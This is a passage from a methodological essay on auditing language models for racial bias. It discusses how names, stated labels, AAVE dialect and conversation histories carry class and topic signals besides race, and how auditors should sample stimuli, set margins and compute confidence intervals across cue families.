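If *r* is 0.119, an observed gap below 0.25 points means only that *d* is below about 2.1 points, roughly the size of a clinically important change. With labels, *r* is close to 1, so the limit on *d* stays near 0.25 points. The same problem affects Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring result. GPT-5.2 recognised 8.6% of the Black first names from their source, and at that rate a limit of 0.036 positions becomes about 0.4. But they also gave surnames, which may have made race easier to infer.

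The calculation assumes that a name affects the answer only when the model would identify the patient as Black if asked. Tonneau and colleagues' dialect results show that a cue can change answers without such recognition, so the true limits may be tighter. Even so, the names in the pain audit can't show whether models hide a bias when race is stated, which is what they were meant to test. Young and Matthews had no outside check on whether readers associate the Hispanic and Asian names in their emergency cases with those groups. In the Q-Pain cases, pronouns as well as names indicated the patient's gender.

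The evidence against a large gap in pain ratings comes mainly from the labels, with modest support from the names. For opioid decisions, neither cue rules out disparities large enough to matter to patients. Vohra and Ravikiran found consistent results across tasks in three fields, but they used only one family of cues, so their results don't show whether other cues would lead to the same conclusion.

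Neither audit included dialect or conversation history, so neither could have detected a dialect penalty like the one Törnberg found. The pain cases describe patients in a clinician's words, so testing dialect there would mean adding the patient's own account of the pain.

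## What each cue carries besides group membership

Cues for the same group differ in how often they lead a model to infer the group and in what else they change in the prompt. A name can suggest a social class, a dialect changes the grammar and formality of the question, and a conversation history adds an exchange about something else. A model can respond to these other features whether or not it infers the user's group.

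### A simple model of a measured disparity

A simple equation shows how the two differences combine. It is an illustration, not an estimate from any study. For one cue, let *s* be the cue strength, *e* the effect on the answer of inferring the group, and *b* the combined effect of the bundled features. Then

disparity = *s* × *e* + *b*

Suppose inferring that a user is Black raises a model's share of favourable answers by 4 percentage points. The strengths below are similar to some that Tonneau and colleagues measured, but the effects are invented.

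| Cue | Strength (*s*) | Effect of inference (*s* × *e*) | Bundled effect (*b*) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.99 | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Name | 0.10 | +0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Dialect | 0.12 | +0.5 | −5 | −4.5 |

The disparity changes sign even though the model always treats users it takes to be Black the same way. The two effects can also cancel. If the name's bundled effect were −0.4 instead of −1, an audit with names would find exact parity. Testing more names would not help if they all suggested the same social class.

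An auditor can measure the disparity and the strength for each cue, but not the inference effect *e* or the bundled effect *b*. Three cues therefore give three equations with four unknowns, since *e* is shared but each cue has its own *b*. Assuming that the label has no bundled effect makes the equations solvable, but that assumption needs its own evidence. Unless the bundled effects are measured separately, the equation can fit any set of disparities, so a good fit is not evidence that it is correct.

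The equation also leaves out interactions. Informal grammar might count against a writer more if the model also takes the writer to be Black, in which case the two effects would not add up. *e* may also differ between cues, since a model may react differently to a race that the user states than to one that it infers. The equation also assumes that the model either infers a race or does not, although a name may only make one race seem somewhat more likely.

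### Names, class and familiarity

American first names reflect class as well as race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) chose 200 first names, mostly from New York birth records, and asked 7,881 people online what race they associated with the names. About 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

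Respondents in Gaddis's study identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least-educated mothers, but 59.5% of the time when they came from the quarter with the most-educated mothers. The difference remained after Gaddis accounted for how often Black mothers gave each name.

An auditor who picks the most recognizable names will therefore tend to pick names that suggest a poorer background. Choosing names that suggest a higher class lowers recognition, which can itself shrink the measured disparity. With an inference effect of +4 points and no class effect, the drop in recognition from 91.8% to 59.5% would reduce the disparity from 3.7 to 2.4 points. If two lists of Black names give different disparities, the cause could be class, recognition or both.

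Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States about the education, income or class they associated with 1,000 full names. On average, respondents ranked White and Asian names highest, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. Three of the study's five surveys used first names mainly from Tzioumis's list, which also supplied names for Tonneau and colleagues' study and for the Q-Pain cases.

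In the fifth survey, respondents also read what degree each person held. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, although the gap was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities. Crabtree and colleagues caution that their surveys prompted respondents to think about class, whereas an employer reading a résumé might not think about it.

Language models can make the same associations. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed 30 full names to four models and ten volunteers in *AgentFairBench*, the benchmark from which Vohra and Ravikiran took their applications. The volunteers rated Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, as lower in status 56% of the time. One model did so 93% of the time, and another, Qwen, never did. Neither the models nor the volunteers ever rated a White name as lower in status.

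The names also differed in familiarity. The volunteers rated Black names 3.01 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.95 for White and Hispanic names. In 95% of their ratings of Hispanic names, they assumed the person was foreign-born, so a measured gap for Hispanic names may reflect assumed immigration status.

In Morla and colleagues' test, all four models identified the intended race of every name, whereas GPT-5.2 recognised between 9% and 36% of the Black names in Tonneau and colleagues' three lists. Morla and colleagues included surnames, took many of their first names from well-known audits, and showed the models only the name. How strongly a name signals race therefore depends on the rest of the prompt and on how researchers ask about race, as well as on the name itself. If surnames raised recognition this much, Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit would rule out much smaller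 gaps than recognition rates for first names alone would suggest.

### Do class signals change decisions?

A reader can associate a name with a lower class without acting on that association. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from applicants' names. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017), reanalysed an experiment on American legislators and found no sign that the class signals in names affected whether they replied.

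*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the elite. Each model divided 100 points between outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points for high-status outcomes than common surnames. The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same record under each surname. In five models, the effect of an elite surname on these scores was equivalent to zero within 0.1 standard deviations, and no model showed a clear elite advantage larger than that.

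Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with eight models its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the near-zero effects on decisions are better evidence than the correlation. Those effects may also depend on the task. The main test gave each model four relevant criteria and their weights, which left little room for a surname to affect the decision. A model given only a short biography might rely on the name more.

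The results of *AgentFairBench* also suggest that class signals have limited influence. Morla and colleagues had four models assess job candidates, loan applicants and patients under names from six groups. In hiring, four combinations of model and instructions showed a significant difference between the groups. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. A penalty for lower status should have put Black names at the bottom, so either there was no such penalty or something else outweighed it.

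Morla and colleagues reported a much larger disparity in an earlier draft because they compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. If scores vary only by chance, the highest and lowest of six are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two scores picked at random. The draft's ratio was roughly 2.4, close to what noise alone would produce.

### Dialect and stated labels

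Models recognise race from dialect so rarely that inference alone may not explain the largest dialect gaps. Inferring a group cannot change the share of "yes" answers by more than 100 points, so *s* × *e* cannot exceed 100 times the cue strength. The models Tonneau and colleagues tested classified at most 14.5% of AAVE writers as Black, so at that rate inference could account for at most 14.5 points of the 30.5-point hireability penalty that Törnberg found. The rest would have to come from bundled features such as informality, or from associations with race that models don't show when asked to classify the writer. Törnberg used mostly different models, so this limit is only a rough guide.

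Even a label, which seems to carry only group membership, can affect how the model understands the task. Weeber and colleagues suggested that a model may treat a user's mention of race as a request for a tailored answer. A label may also make the prompt look like a bias test. Either effect would be included in *b*, so the +4 points in the example could partly be a reaction to the mention of race itself.

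### Conversation histories and their topics

Conversation histories carry more additional information than any other cue, and Neplenbroek and colleagues examined that information in the most detail. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B with 34,532 conversations and compared the models' advice by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, region and other characteristics.

The groups differed significantly at the 1% level in 136 of 240 comparisons, when chance alone would produce two or three. But the significant salary gaps averaged only $342, while individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The count of 136 may also be too high, because the tests treated every conversation as independent even though participants in the Community Alignment Dataset contributed about 22 each.

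To adjust its advice to a user's group, a model must first infer the group. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how well Kimi K2.6 could infer seven user characteristics, including ethnicity. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two, gender and English proficiency, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older.

A model might still encode a characteristic that it cannot report. To check, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a characteristic from a model's internal activity. The best probes scored about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 0.5. Llama and Gemma therefore encoded a little information about their users' groups, but the probes do not show that the models used it.

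#### Topic as the best predictor

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to predict the advice from the users' demographics and from features of the conversation, including its topic, emotions, politeness, readability and length. Topic was generally the best predictor. Discussing pets made models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor, while asking for creative writing made them less likely to. Conversations about job hunting, which lowered the salaries that models recommended, also made models more likely to tell users that they qualified for government benefits.

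The evidence that topic affects a model's answers is strongest in the Community Alignment Dataset, where researchers gave most participants their opening prompt. Because these participants did not choose their topics, the topics' effects are unlikely to reflect demographic differences in topic choice. In PRISM, participants chose their own topics within broad instructions, and topic was a weaker predictor. It ranked below several other features for Qwen's salary and political answers.

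In PRISM, topic and group explain little of the variation in recommended salaries. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discuss the same topic receive advice that differs by $1,483 on average. Changing the topic raises that difference by $173 to $194, while changing the group raises it by $4 to $25. Most of the variation therefore comes from something else in the conversations. PRISM's topics are only 22 broad clusters, so finer differences in subject matter may account for some of it.

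Topics can still act as proxies for groups when people choose what to discuss. Younger PRISM users talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary advice. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often and were more likely to be told to see a doctor. However, adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 15%, so topic seems to explain a modest part of the group gaps, though it explains much more of the variation between individual conversations.

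Neplenbroek and colleagues also told Llama and Qwen to keep their advice free of bias based on users' characteristics. The number of significant gaps fell from 16 to 9 on political questions but only from 15 to 14 on benefits, and it stayed at 18 on salaries. One would expect this if the models were mostly responding to something other than the user's group.

#### The earlier study of the same conversations

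The study largely reproduces the test by Kearney and colleagues, who concluded that models are "extremely sensitive" to markers of identity. They gave Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B the PRISM conversations, followed by advice questions. For Llama, answers to almost half the medical questions differed significantly between Black and White users.

That figure can be consistent with the tiny gaps that Neplenbroek and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability of "yes" and counted the questions on which it differed between groups, however small the difference. With about 8,000 conversations, a test can detect a shift in probability that would rarely turn a "yes" into a "no". For salaries, both studies reported the size of the gaps, and their results are similar.

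Kearney and colleagues controlled for the instructions that PRISM's participants had received, but did not examine which features of the conversations produced the gaps. Geography is especially important for race, because most of PRISM's Black participants were from Africa and most of its African participants were Black. A gap between Black and White users in the full collection could reflect where they lived or what they discussed there. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using only American participants.

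Topic might also explain why the two models in Kearney and colleagues' study tended to favour opposite groups on legal questions (a correlation of −0.52), even though they tended to favour the same groups on medical and political questions (0.68 and 0.81). Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the same topic could have opposite effects on different models' legal advice. For example, conversations about abortion made Gemma's answers more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable. If groups differ in how often they raise such topics, the gaps between them in legal advice would run in opposite directions in different models. This remains a conjecture because the two studies used different models.

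### Looking for race inside the model

Prompts can reveal a model's use of race only indirectly. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for this use of race in the internal activity of two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit university applicants or hire job candidates, and only each person's name suggested a race.

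They searched for the part of the model's activity that carried the name's effect. For each pair of applicants, they copied a candidate part of the activity from one applicant's prompt into the other's and checked whether this had the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. In Gemma, the best match used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at the last word of the prompt, and it predicted the result of swapping names up to 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's activity in those dimensions with the average across races.

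The bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions on the same profile under four races, taken as a mean over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that race never changed a decision, and the maximum is 50. The averaging method reduced Gemma's score by 57% in admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and by 38% in hiring, from 8.55 to 5.31. Telling Gemma not to discriminate had raised both scores and more than doubled the hiring score.

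Nguyen and Tan next tested whether the dimensions they had found in admissions would work elsewhere. The dimensions also worked in hiring, where they reduced the score from 7.28 to 2.67. The other two tests kept the admissions task but changed the prompt. The table gives Gemma's acceptance rates.

| Admissions prompt | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in a paragraph | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
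| The same, after averaging | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Names in a bulleted list | 42.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| The same, after averaging | 1.3% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Race stated, no name | 68.0% | 57.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% |
| The same, after averaging | 73.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 68.8% |

With a bulleted list, the intervention made Gemma reject almost everyone, so the smaller gaps are little evidence of fairness. With race stated, the intervention reduced the gaps substantially, but averaging all the activity in that layer did too, so the reduction is no evidence that the dimensions represent race. The approach worked less well in LLaMA, where it reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring and barely transferred.

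In the same table, Gemma accepted White applicants 12 points more often than Black applicants when names indicated race, but 38 points less often when the prompt stated it. The additive model can reproduce this reversal only with a large bundled effect. If a label always reveals race and carries nothing else, *e* is +38 points. The bundled effect of the names would then have to be −16 points at a name strength of 0.10, or −50 at a strength of 1. A simpler explanation is that Gemma, a small model from 2024, responds differently to stated race than to inferred race, which breaks the assumption of a single *e*.

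Nguyen and Tan call the dimensions they found a "race subspace", but their search would pick up anything about a name that affects the decision. If Gemma also responded to the social class a name suggests, class would be part of the same subspace. This would help explain why the subspace did not clearly work for stated race. The failure with a bulleted list needs a different explanation, because that prompt still used names. It changed the layout, the wording and the stated acceptance rate, so Gemma may encode the same information differently in different prompts.

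### Confounds to remove, or part of belonging to a group?

Crabtree and colleagues describe two ways to interpret the class signal in names. If it is "a bug, not a feature", a name is a poor measure of race, and researchers should look for Black and White names that suggest the same class. If it is "a feature, not a bug", assumptions about class are part of how racial discrimination works, so removing them would hide some of the discrimination. They think the better choice depends on the study. The same two views apply to informality in a dialect and topic in a conversation.

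Removing bundled features makes the most sense when an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to race itself. A model that marks down every name suggesting poverty would also mark down White applicants with such names, and teaching it to ignore race would not fix that. But matching names on class may also remove part of what the auditor wants to measure. If people assume that someone is poor because they think the person is Black, that assumption is an effect of race.

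Auditors have the strongest reason to keep the features bundled with a cue in their test when they want to know whether Black users receive worse answers, because worse advice harms a user whether or not the model inferred a race. Some of these features can justify different advice, such as a medical condition mentioned earlier in the conversation. But an interest in luxury travel does not justify recommending a higher salary when the question already describes the job and the user's experience.

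Keeping the features bundled with a cue makes sense only if they resemble those of real users, and for many test cues they do not. For example, Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a distinctively Black name.

How often each cue occurs can even determine the direction of the overall disparity. Take the invented model from the start of this section, and suppose that 5% of Black users state their race, 20% give a distinctive name, 10% write in AAVE, and the rest give no cue. If nobody gives more than one cue, the average disparity for Black users is

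0.05 × 4.0 + 0.20 × (−0.6) + 0.10 × (−4.5) = −0.37 points

If 15% state their race and 5% write in AAVE, the average becomes +0.26 points. The model and its response to each cue are the same in both cases.

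## What a replication across cue families would need to show

Researchers don't know enough about how often users give each cue to weight the results by frequency and estimate a disparity for Black users as a whole. The other way to support a claim about the group is to show that the disparity persists when the cue changes.

### Several families and many instances

A replication needs to test several families of cue, because each family carries its own features besides group membership. If names, labels, dialect and conversation histories all lower the measured outcomes by similar amounts, the explanation is probably something the four have in common, and group membership is the obvious candidate.

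Within each family, the auditor also needs many names, label wordings, dialect texts or conversations. Psychologists call this stimulus sampling. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) argues that an experiment with one example of each category has an effective sample size of one, however many people take part.

Their best illustration is research on child witnesses. Mock jurors found young children less credible than adults in some studies, more credible in others, and no different in others still. Each study had filmed only one or two witnesses of each age reading from a script. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and found that credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than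 a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier studies had mostly compared individual witnesses rather than age groups.

A bias audit with one name per group has the same weakness. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, one model appeared to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's, but only when the man was named Greg Baker.

Linguists call the statistical version of this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies it to claims about GPT-4 and retells a thought experiment from the 1960s. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs and finds that nouns score significantly higher on a language task, while another picks different words and finds the opposite, also significantly. Both treated their few words as if they were the whole language. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) makes the same criticism of experiments that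 use photographs of particular Black and White people. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains the usual remedy, a mixed model, which is a regression that treats the words or photographs as a sample from a larger population.

In a bias audit, the standard error of a gap should reflect variation between names, texts or conversations, as well as between answers. Törnberg averaged the answers for each text before running the main dialect test, so the sample for hireability was the 15 pairs of introductions, regardless of how many answers each received. Vohra and Ravikiran included a random effect for each pair of names and repeated the analysis leaving out each name in turn.

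The number of instances an auditor needs depends on how much they vary. If average results have a standard deviation of *s* points between instances and each group has *n* instances, the standard error of the gap is at least

SE = √(2*s*² / *n*)

Suppose *s* is 1.3 points for names and 5 points for conversations. A standard error of 0.4 points then requires about 21 names or more than 300 conversations per group.

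A replication should also use new instances. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new and often larger set of stimuli, in case the original result came from peculiarities of the old ones. Vohra and Ravikiran reused the 40 name pairs from Lukk's study of charitable aid. That made the two studies easier to compare, but any peculiarity of those names would affect both.

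### Why a second name list is not a second family

A second list of names tests whether a result depends on the particular names in the first, but not whether it depends on using names at all.

Counting each list of names as a separate cue also gives names extra weight. Tonneau and colleagues compared each cue's direction with the most common direction in its cell. Across the 9 cells for race, dialect differed from the most common direction in 6 and conversation histories in 5, while names rarely did. But names supplied three of the eight cue versions in most of those cells, so they strongly influenced which direction was most common. An auditor can avoid this by averaging the lists into one result for names before comparing families.

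### Checking what the model responds to

For each cue, the auditor should ask the model in a separate session which group it infers, and report the answer next to the gap. This matters most when there is no gap, since a model can't respond to group membership it hasn't detected. But the answer doesn't always predict the gap. Models can recognize a cue without acting on it, as with the elite surnames in Abdullah X's study. OLMo2 never classified AAVE writers as Black, yet it had the largest dialect disparities of Tonneau and colleagues' three models.

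The auditor also needs control cues, which carry the same bundled features without signalling the group.

| Family | Main bundled features | Possible control cue |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Social class, familiarity | White names that readers rate similarly for class and familiarity |
| Stated labels | Any mention of a personal trait | A label for an irrelevant trait, such as "User is left-handed" |
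| Dialect | Informality, rewording | Informal English without distinctive AAVE features, and an SAE paraphrase |
| Conversation history | Topic, length | White users' conversations on the same topics and of similar length |

If the control lowers the model's answers as much as the original cue does, the bundled features are enough to explain the gap. Several audits already include such controls. Bui and colleagues compared German dialect with deliberately corrupted standard German. Morla and colleagues tested whether asking a model to reason changes its decisions, using as a control an instruction of the same length that did not mention reasoning. Vohra and Ravikiran divided names from a single race and gender into made-up groups, so any gap between those groups had to be a false positive.

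A replication could also cross two cues, as in the proposed test of names and dialect. *It's How You Ask* (2026) crossed writing styles associated with women and men with an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The writing style changed the models' responses, but the name had virtually no effect. However, a model might treat "Sign off as" followed by a name as an instruction about what to write, not as information about the user.

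### A margin and a test plan fixed in advance

Before collecting data, the auditor should choose the smallest gap that would matter. Otherwise, the auditor can call a half-point gap a "reversal" or "practically zero" depending on which result they want. Kondapally and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to ratings of determination. The dialect gap changed sign, but they did not count this as a meaningful reversal because the effects were below 0.2 standard deviations.

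The margin should be based on the consequences of the decision. With a margin of 1 percentage point, for example, the smallest difference worth acting on is ten fewer favourable answers per thousand users. Vohra and Ravikiran instead based their margins on another study's results. That is a good way to test whether the earlier finding replicates, but it doesn't show whether a smaller gap would harm anyone.

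The plan should also state how the auditor will correct for multiple tests. Four families, three outcomes and two comparisons between groups make 24 tests. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be about 71%.

Whether an auditor needs to correct for testing several cues depends on the claim. If the auditor plans to report bias when any of four cues shows a gap, there are four chances of a false alarm, and the auditor needs to correct for them. The auditor needs no correction across cues if the plan is to report bias only when all four show a gap in the same direction, because four false alarms in the same direction would be extremely unlikely.

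But requiring a significant result in all four families makes it easier to miss a real gap. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, all four will detect it only about 41% of the time. Raising that 41% to 80% takes roughly 60% more data per family. So a non-significant result in one family is not by itself a disagreement, and the auditor should also compare the sizes of the gaps.

### Four gaps analysed in two ways

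Suppose an auditor has done all this and measured the gap in favourable answers between Black-cued and White-cued users under four cues. A negative gap means that Black-cued users received fewer favourable answers. The numbers are invented, and each gap has a standard error of 0.4 points.

| | Names | Label | Dialect | History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.5 | −2.0 | −6.0 | +0.3 | −2.05 |
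| Model B | −2.0 | −2.4 | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.28 |

The averages are similar. To calculate a 95% confidence interval for each one, the auditor has to decide what the four cues represent.

If the claim concerns only these four cues, the auditor can treat the families as fixed. The only uncertainty is then the measurement error in each gap, which averaging reduces:

SE = 0.4 / √4 = 0.2

interval = average ± 1.96 × 0.2

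For model A, this gives −2.44 to −1.66. It looks like strong evidence of a disparity of about 2 points.

If the claim is about Black users however they reveal their race, the four families stand in for other cues that the auditor could have used. The uncertainty then depends on how much the gaps differ from one another. For *k* families with gaps *g*₁ to *g*ₖ and average *M*, their standard deviation is

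*s* = √( Σ(*g*ᵢ − *M*)² / (*k* − 1) )

and the interval is

*M* ± *t* × *s* / √*k*

The multiplier *t* replaces 1.96 because the auditor must estimate the spread from very few numbers. With four families, *t* is 3.18. For model A, *s* is 2.80, so the interval is −2.05 ± 3.18 × 1.40.

| | Families treated as fixed | Families treated as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2.44 to −1.66 | −6.5 to +2.4 |
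| Model B | −2.67 to −1.88 | −3.3 to −1.3 |

For model A, the second interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that a new cue would on average show a disadvantage for Black users. For model B, the data still support that claim because the four cues give similar gaps.

Both calculations are valid, but they answer different questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. It is a mistake to calculate the narrower interval and then make a claim about the wider population. In medicine, *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 reviews that assumed a single common effect and found potentially moderate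 or large differences between studies in 26 of them.

More answers would hardly help with model A. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the uncertainty in a score among its sources. In a simple version for this audit, with *F* families, *I* instances per family and *R* answers per instance,

variance of the average gap = *V*(families) / *F* + *V*(instances) / (*F* × *I*) + *V*(answers) / (*F* × *I* × *R*)

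Each *V* is the variance from that source. Asking more questions reduces only the last term. For model A, differences between families account for about 98% of the total, so even measuring all four gaps perfectly would barely narrow the interval.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this method to language-model evaluations. In the safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included variation from sources such as prompt wording and the model that graded the answers. In simulations, collecting more items made the usual confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one prompt and one grader.

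With the formula for a sample of families, counting name lists separately can make the interval too narrow. Suppose the auditor of model A adds two more lists, with gaps of −0.4 and −0.6, and treats all six results as separate families. The interval shrinks from −6.5 to +2.4 to about −4.0 to +0.9, just over half its original width, although the auditor has learned nothing about any other kind of cue.

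### The weakness of having only four families

Four numbers are too few to measure a spread well. For model A, the estimated standard deviation is 2.8 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4. If the spread and average gap stayed the same, the auditor would need about ten cue families for the average gap's interval to exclude zero, and researchers don't have ten different families.

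Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, gives a formula in its handbook for predicting the range where the effect in a new, similar study would fall. For a new cue, the formula predicts a gap between about −11.9 and +7.8 points with model A, and between −4.2 and −0.4 with model B. Cochrane recommends such intervals only with about five or more studies, because with fewer they can be far too wide or too narrow.

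An interval can also be very narrow by chance. If the four gaps were −1.9, −2.0, −2.0 and −2.1, the interval would extend only 0.13 points on either side of the average. But each gap has a standard error of 0.4, so such close agreement would be partly luck. Reporting the wider of the two intervals avoids overstating the precision.

A larger problem is that the cue families are not a random sample. Researchers chose them for convenience, and nobody can list all the possible cues they could have chosen from. The calculation also assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, and four gaps are too few to test that. The wider interval is best read as a warning about generalizing from these cues, not as a precise probability.

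The same difficulty arises in measuring other properties of language models. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five question formats to measure how models rank 15 outcomes on subjects such as being shut down. A model's ranking depended so much on the format that the reliability coefficient was only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hung estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

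*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested safety with four benchmarks and four scaffolds (software that structures a model's work). Its reliability coefficient was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval came from resampling only five models, so it reflects the small number of models as well as how much they varied across tests.

### What an auditor may report

In the table below, a cue shows a clear gap if the gap is statistically significant under the test plan and at least as large as the margin. A replication should also define "similar size" in advance. Here it means that the largest gap is no more than twice the smallest, though this cutoff is not an established standard.

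| Pattern across families | What the auditor may report | What the results don't support |
|---|---|---|
| **Same sign, similar size:** every family shows a clear gap in the same direction | A disparity for the group on this task, with the gap for each cue, the range and the average | The same gap for other models or tasks |
| **Same sign, different size:** all clear gaps have the same direction, but their sizes differ widely or some families show no clear gap | A disparity under the cues that show it, with the full range. The direction can apply to the group only if every family shows a clear gap | One figure for the size of the group's disadvantage |
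| **Opposite signs:** at least two clear gaps point in opposite directions | A separate result for each cue, and the fact that they conflict | A claim that the model favours or disfavours the group overall |
| **All equivalent to zero:** every family passes an equivalence test | No gap larger than the margin under these cues, with the recognition rate for each | That the model is fair, or that other cues would show no gap |

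With a margin of 1 point, model B fits the first row and model A the second. Model A has clear gaps for labels and dialect. Its history gap is equivalent to zero because the 90% interval, −0.4 to just under +1.0, lies within the margin. The positive sign is therefore not evidence of a reversal. The interval for names, −1.2 to +0.2, includes both zero and gaps larger than the margin, so the result for names is inconclusive.

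An accurate report on model A would therefore be that the rate of favourable answers was 2 points lower for Black-cued users when the prompt stated their race, and 6 points lower when they wrote in AAVE. The audit found no gap above 1 point after conversations by Black users, and the test with names was inconclusive.

Publishing the result for every cue also makes it harder to report only a convenient one. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes multiverse analysis as a defence against such "fairness hacking". The researcher lists every reasonable choice at each step of an analysis, runs every combination and publishes the whole distribution of results. For a bias audit, the choices would include the cue, its position in the prompt and the question format. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data. It found that a malicious researcher could have reversed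 the sign of 68% of the significant effects by choosing the model and prompt.

The combinations in a multiverse analysis still need to be counted carefully, because if most of them use names, a statement such as "80% of analyses found no gap" mainly describes the results for names.

### Is agreement the right thing to ask for?

One objection is that the cues differ in kind, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. A label is a stated fact about the user, while a dialect is a way of writing. Messing's conditions for averaging over versions of a prompt make this objection more precise. The versions must all measure the same construct and keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant. AAVE changes the wording of the question, and a conversation history adds new content, so by that standard it is a mistake to treat cue families as a random sample.

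The objection is sound, but it counts against the broad claim more than against the test. An auditor who says that a model is biased against Black users assumes that the cues share something. If they don't, the auditor should report separate results for labels, names and dialect, and make no claim about the group. Tonneau and colleagues similarly want auditors to find out which parts of each cue produce the differences, rather than look for one demographic effect that is the same under every cue.

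A penalty on AAVE harms people even if names show no gap, and an auditor following the table can still report it. A claim about a dialect penalty needs many texts, a control for informality and a margin, but it doesn't need support from names. In model A, the 6-point dialect gap is the most important finding, and a company should not dismiss it because another cue showed no gap.

The average of −2.05 would hide that finding. Cochrane warns that quoting an average can mislead when studies find effects in opposite directions. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a psychology experiment in which students chose partners from photographs. On average, an expansive "power pose" made no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%). But the effect was significant for about half of the Black partners, and students chose one of them 47% of the time in a closed pose and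 13% in an expansive one.

Simonsohn also disputes treating stimuli as a random sample. He argues that researchers should choose stimuli so that any effect they find is likely to have the proposed cause, then check whether the results are consistent across stimuli. Five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be enough. The related article *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes a systematic way to select them from different strata. For names, an auditor could define the strata by social class and familiarity.

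This is probably better advice for choosing among four families than any averaging formula, because the auditor can see all four results at once. The number of names sampled within a family still matters. Ten names are enough to show that one of them produces unusual results, but estimating a gap of a point or two after varied conversations requires hundreds of names.

### Realism and cost

Some researchers would give more weight to realistic cues, and Weeber and colleagues argue for human conversation histories partly because they are more realistic. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to estimate how much worse the model's advice is for Black users in practice. Equal weights are no more neutral, since they imply that all four cues are equally common. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights in their own benchmark reflect the wish to cover many conditions, not how often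 each one occurs.

There is little data for setting realistic weights, and realistic cues are harder to control. Until better data exist, an auditor can publish the results for each cue family separately and let a clinic or employer apply weights that suit its own users.

A replication across four cue families could use far fewer prompts than the 14.8 million in Tonneau and colleagues' study. If a model gives a favourable answer 70% of the time and the answers are independent, estimating the difference between two groups with a standard error of 0.4 points takes about 26,000 answers per group in each family. The total for four families is about 210,000, less than 2% of the prompts in that study, although variation between instances would increase the number needed.

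Auditors can also spread a small budget across more conditions, as Gan and colleagues did with their templates. Covering four conditions instead of one cut the average error in their scores by about 40% without requiring more answers.

Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the largest source of variation, then spending the budget there. In a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three grading models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only about another 5%.

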